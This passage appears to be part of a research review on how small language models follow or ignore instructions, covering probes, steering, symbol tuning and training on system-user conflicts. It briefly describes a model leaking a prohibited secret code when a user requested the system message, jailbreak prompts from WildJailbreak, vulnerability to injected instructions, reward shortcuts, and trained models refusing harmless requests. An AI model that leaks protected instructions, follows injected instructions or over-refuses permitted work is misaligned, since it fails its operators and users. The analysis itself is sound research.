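These figures average over all layers and positions, including positions before the response begins, so they understate how well the probes can perform. The best linear probes reached 0.85 to 0.95 while the models processed the response, so even the 0.5-billion-parameter model's internal state contained a good deal of information about whether a response complied. The JSON result is weaker evidence than the others because every prompt in that task asks for JSON, and the probe only has to recognise malformed text.

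Rocchetti and Ferrara read the general probe's lower accuracy as evidence against a single mechanism for following instructions. They think a model coordinates separate skills, such as counting words and recognising sentiment. The general probe scored 4 to 8 points below the average of the nine specialist probes, but it beat the topic specialist in all three models. The gap could also arise if the model had a shared signal of compliance, because a specialist can combine that signal with clues specific to its own task.

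An experiment with erasure provides better evidence. If a probe has weights w, the following step removes from h everything that the probe could read:

h′ = h − [ (w · h) / (w · w) ] w

The researchers trained a new probe on what was left, erased its direction too, and continued until accuracy fell below 55%. Then they measured how much the erasure had harmed the probe for another task:

drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

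A probe that falls from 0.9 to 0.7 has a drop of 0.5, because it has lost half its advantage over guessing. Erasing the information that the general probe used had little effect on most of the specialist probes, so most of them did not depend on what the tasks had in common. Some specialist probes did rely on information that others used, but the pattern differed between models. In Llama, for instance, the topic probe relied on information that the sentiment and forbidden-word probes also used.

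The smallest model's signals were also less specific to instructions. For several tasks, they were stronger in open-ended text with no instruction than in responses to instructions, so the probes were probably detecting general features of the text. In Llama, most of the signals were close to zero in open-ended text. Rocchetti and Ferrara suggest that larger models keep the relevant skills more distinct from everything else. Differences in training could also explain this pattern, because the three models come from three developers.

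The experiment doesn't support their other conclusion, that models check their compliance while writing and don't plan it in advance. They base this on the probes doing no better than guessing until the response began. But the researchers had collected the responses beforehand, from four language models and existing datasets, and fed each one in after a prompt, so the models wrote nothing during the test. A model's state at the end of the prompt depends only on the prompt, so it can't contain information about whether a good or bad response will follow. The probes had to score about 0.5 at that point even if the models do plan.

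The same feature of the design limits what the study shows about small models. Their internal states distinguish text that complies with an instruction from text that doesn't, which is useful for following the instruction but isn't the same as following it. A model could recognise that a review is negative when the prompt asked for a positive one, and still write a negative review.

### Predicting what the model will do

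Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, used probes to predict, before a model began its response, whether it would follow instructions from IFEval. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on new requests with familiar types of instruction, and between 0.50 and 0.56 on new types of instruction.

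The models' states before they started writing therefore contained information about whether they would comply, which Rocchetti and Ferrara's design could not have detected. But the signal seems to be specific to each type of instruction. A probe trained on word limits and required keywords would be almost useless for predicting whether the model was about to break a ban on commas. The two studies both support this, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues' probes also failed to carry over from one category of constraint to another.

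Heo and colleagues also pushed the models' internal states in the direction their probes associated with success. This raised compliance by 2 to 6 percentage points, so the direction had a small influence on behaviour. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo et al., 2025) found that using internal states to estimate whether a response had complied worked better than other methods, but was still inadequate in more complex cases.

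### Why a readable signal need not be a cause

A probe finds numbers that vary with an outcome, but the model may not use those numbers to produce it. Suppose two of the numbers in h always rise and fall together, but only one affects the next token. A probe may put all its weight on the other and still predict the output perfectly, even though changing that number would do nothing. Similarly, in the steering of Llama-3.1-8B, the direction that best predicted the model's choice between two instructions had little effect on that choice.

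Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, probed the same model on an enlarged version of Geng and colleagues' set of conflicts, which covered conflicts between system and user messages and between people of different standing. The probe used the model's state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the response would meet the higher-ranking constraint, the lower-ranking one or neither. It scored above 0.89, and most of the rise in its score came within the first 10 of the model's 32 layers.

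The score is less impressive than it looks because it is an AUROC pooled over the three outcomes, so a probe can raise it just by giving the most common outcome a higher probability. If 80% of responses obeyed the user and the rest were split evenly between the other two outcomes, a probe that output those percentages for every prompt would score 0.85.

Zeng also estimated how much each constraint's tokens raised or lowered the score of the first token the model chose. The two constraints had opposite effects in 26% of the conflicts between system and user messages, compared with 16% of the conflicts between majority and minority views in the prompt. When the effects were opposite, Zeng's measure favoured the system's constraint only 11% of the time, but the majority's 72% of the time. Zeng interprets the opposite effects as a sign that the model detects the conflict. But requests for Spanish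 and English would raise the scores of different first words even if nothing in the network compared the two requests.

Since the model obeyed the majority much more readily than it obeyed the system message, Zeng tried to transfer some of this obedience. The steering direction was the model's average state on majority prompts minus its average state on system prompts. The main test asked for the capital of China. The system message demanded fewer than five words and the user demanded more than 30, or the reverse. Stronger steering shortened the answers in both cases. Based on individual examples, Zeng describes this as better instruction following that ignores role. The steering could equally have just favoured short answers, because it never produced the longer answer that one of the two messages always required.

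### What success after retraining would show

Retraining tests the ability more directly, because the outcome is the model's behaviour. If a model ignores an unusual instruction but follows it after a little training, its size can't have been what prevented it, since the training didn't change that. The less training it takes, the more likely the model already had most of what it needed.

A failure after retraining is harder to interpret, because the training may have been unsuitable. Jang and colleagues trained OPT models only on negated prompts, so the models' poor results afterwards don't show that they were too small to learn when to give a wrong answer.

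Success is also ambiguous if the test closely resembles the training. Suppose a developer trained the smallest Qwen3.5 model on thousands of requests to give the opposite of a review's sentiment, and its failure rate on new reviews fell from 96% to 5%. This would show that the model is large enough to reverse a label, but it might only have learned one more task, swapping the labels when it sees the word "opposite". If it also began to choose incorrect options on science questions when asked to, that would be much better evidence that it could let an instruction override a habit.

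### Symbol tuning

In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried to restore Flan-PaLM's ability to follow flipped labels, which instruction tuning had weakened. They trained it on prompts that contained worked examples but no instructions. They replaced the usual labels with arbitrary symbols, such as "Foo" for favourable reviews and "Bar" for unfavourable ones, so the model could learn what a symbol meant only from the examples. The training data came from 22 public datasets and used about 30,000 symbols. None of the training prompts had flipped labels.

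This training was light. The 8-billion-parameter model took 4,000 steps, or about an hour on 64 of Google's chips, compared with 40,000 steps for its original instruction tuning. The table shows accuracy on six new two-label datasets with every label flipped. A model that does the task perfectly and follows the flipped labels would score 100%. As a control, the researchers gave other copies of the models the same number of steps of ordinary instruction tuning.

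| Flan-PaLM version | Before | After more instruction tuning | After symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 26.5% | 26.3% | 53.0% |
| 62B | 23.8% | 24.2% | 57.5% |
| 62B, longer pretraining | 27.3% | 26.5% | 62.3% |
| 540B | 20.7% | 19.2% | 54.7% |

Symbol tuning raised scores to about double or more at every model size, while further instruction tuning barely changed them. However, a score of 53% is close to the 50% expected from guessing, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the averages are not significantly better than chance.

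After symbol tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model classified about 71% of the items in these six datasets correctly when the labels had their usual meanings. With flipped labels, it would therefore score about 71% if it always followed the examples and 29% if it always ignored them. It scored 53%, a little above the midpoint. Before symbol tuning, it would have scored about 24% by ignoring the examples, and it scored 26.5%. Symbol tuning therefore took the model from almost never following the flipped labels to following them somewhat more than half the time.

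Wei and colleagues report that symbol-tuned models followed flipped labels about as well as the base models did, or better. This suggests that instruction tuning had made the models less likely to use the ability but had not destroyed it, even in models with 8 billion parameters.

On eleven new tasks with ordinary labels and a written instruction, symbol tuning lowered the smallest model's average accuracy from 63.9% to 57.6%, while all the larger models improved slightly. More instruction tuning also lowered it, to 59.9%, so the symbols don't account for the whole loss. But when the prompt had ordinary labels and no instruction, symbol tuning lowered accuracy by 7.3 points and more instruction tuning by only 0.3.

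The small model's results depended on the kind of symbols used in training. When all the symbols were numbers, its score with flipped labels rose only to 33.3%, and with strings of letters it rose to 34.3%. With ordinary words, it reached 54.8%. On the eleven tasks with normal labels and instructions, its accuracy rose to 66.9% after training with numbers but fell to 60.6% after training with words. Wei and colleagues suggest that a small model may learn to treat every word used as a label as arbitrary, even when its meaning would help. That would make the model better with flipped labels and worse with ordinary ones, which is different from learning when to set a habit aside.

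When the researchers mixed symbol tuning with ordinary instruction tuning, models of each size they tested followed flipped labels more often as the share of symbol data increased. We would expect this from the toy case in the section on training, because a larger share of the examples penalized a model for relying on a label's usual meaning.

Flipped labels were new to the models, so some of what they learned from one kind of unusual prompt transferred to another. But both kinds require a model to infer a rule from examples. The researchers didn't test whether symbol tuning makes a model more likely to obey a plain instruction to give the opposite label.

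### Training on conflicting messages

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained small models to prioritize the system message. They started from a public set of prompts in which the system message contains a constraint that a program can check and the user message contains a task. They had a version of Anthropic's Claude rewrite the user message in half of these prompts to conflict with the constraint. In one example, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections. The user asks for a five-step plan for a cheap, healthy meal, and Claude's rewrite adds a request to avoid special formatting.

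The resulting dataset has 7,192 prompts. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and reinforcement learning rewarded them when the answer met the system's constraint. During training, the system message also included a hint to think about how the two messages were related and a reminder that the system message takes precedence.

The table shows the percentage scores on the conflicts in IHEval. The third column gives the untrained models the same hint.

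| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning and hint | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 16.5 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.2 | 32.1 | 34.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1 | 34.8 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1 | 40.7 | 47.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.9 | 71.1 | 91.0 | 92.5 |

Stating the rule in the prompt raised the largest model's score by 20 points, and training then added less than two more. For Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, stating the rule added only two points and training added another 23. So a small model may be able to learn to apply a rule through training even when stating the rule in the prompt has little effect. A developer who tried only different prompts would have underestimated what Qwen3-4B could learn.

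Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which also has about 4 billion parameters, is a less clear case. Its score rose by 18 points when the two messages conflicted and by 21 points when they agreed. Its developers had trained it mainly for mathematics, and it may simply have become better at meeting format constraints. Qwen3-4B already scored about 85 on messages that agreed and gained only two points there, so its improvement was mostly specific to conflicts.

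Two comparisons on Qwen3-8B suggest that the reward mattered. Training with random rewards didn't improve the model's IHEval score. Training it instead with SFT on a larger model's reasoning and answers helped it handle conflicts better but made it substantially worse at general reasoning. Reinforcement learning caused no such loss in any of the five models.

### Shortcuts and transfer

A model can earn this reward without learning that system messages have authority. The program checks only the system message's constraint, whether or not the user's message conflicts with it, so a model that ignored every formatting request from a user would pass. Qwen3-4B probably did not learn this shortcut, because it did slightly better on IFEval after training than before. In that test, the user's message contained the constraints, and the system message told the model to follow the user faithfully.

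A shortcut based on position is harder to rule out. The system message always comes first, so a model could get the same reward by favouring the earliest constraint. Zheng and colleagues could test this by moving the system's constraint to the start of the user's message and checking whether the trained model still favoured it. If it did, the training would have taught a preference for early instructions rather than for the system role. The hint also states the rule in every prompt, so the trained models may apply the rule well when reminded of it and less well otherwise.

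IHEval is also only a moderately new test for these models, because its format conflicts use IFEval's constraint types and the training data came from a set built around the same types. The safety tests provide better evidence of transfer, because the training data contained nothing about safety. The researchers put general rules in the system message, including one against answering questions about dangerous topics such as bomb-making. They then gave the models harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Compared with the best untrained version, Qwen3-4B improved by 18.6 percentage points, Qwen3-8B by 22.8 and Qwen3-14B by 27.6.

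A constraint on highlighting is very different from a rule about dangerous questions, so the models had learned more than a list of formats. But a model can pass the safety test by refusing, which is already familiar from its earlier training. The models became slightly less helpful with harmless requests, and Zheng and colleagues say further experiments are needed to separate better judgement from excessive refusal. Phi-4-mini-reasoning also became more vulnerable to attacks in which the user tries to insert new instructions. None of these tests required a small model to produce an unusual answer that its training hadn't covered.

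### Recognising a conflict without acting on it

Large models can fail to use an ability they clearly have. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, gave Gemma-4-31B a system message that required English and a later user message that asked for French. The model answered in English 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange separated the two messages, and never when eight did. Yet it was almost always right when asked directly whether the messages conflicted or whether a response broke the rule.

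They also examined the written reasoning of three large models to find where each failure began. A model might overlook one of the instructions, notice both but prioritize the wrong one, or reach the right decision and then not carry it out. In one case, the system message prohibited the model from revealing a secret code, and the user asked for the system message as a program outline. The model noted the prohibition in its reasoning but included the code in its answer. The categories are approximate, because written reasoning isn't a complete record of what happens inside a model and another language model sorted the failures.

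Kariyappa and Suh then had the models check for conflicts before answering, or review a draft and correct it. The better of these checks reduced violations of format rules by 81% to 99% without retraining the models. For these models, much of the problem was that they didn't use their ability to spot conflicts unless prompted.

The same remedy may not work for small models. Kariyappa and Suh tested only models with at least 31 billion parameters. In He and colleagues' test, models with fewer than 7 billion parameters often failed to find contradictions even when asked to look for them. A model that can't reliably detect a conflict can't correct its answer by checking for one, though it might still learn to favour the right message.

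The retraining experiments also did not include the smallest models. The smallest models in the two experiments had 8 billion and about 4 billion parameters, whereas the Qwen3.5 models that most often ignored the request for a different answer had 0.8 and 2 billion. Researchers could train those two on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-label requests, then test them on incorrect options and doubled sums. They could also use a linear probe to look for the requested label before and after the training. If the probe could already read the label before the training, the training would only have to connect that label to the output. If it could read the label only afterwards, the training must have taught the model to combine the sentiment with the instruction.
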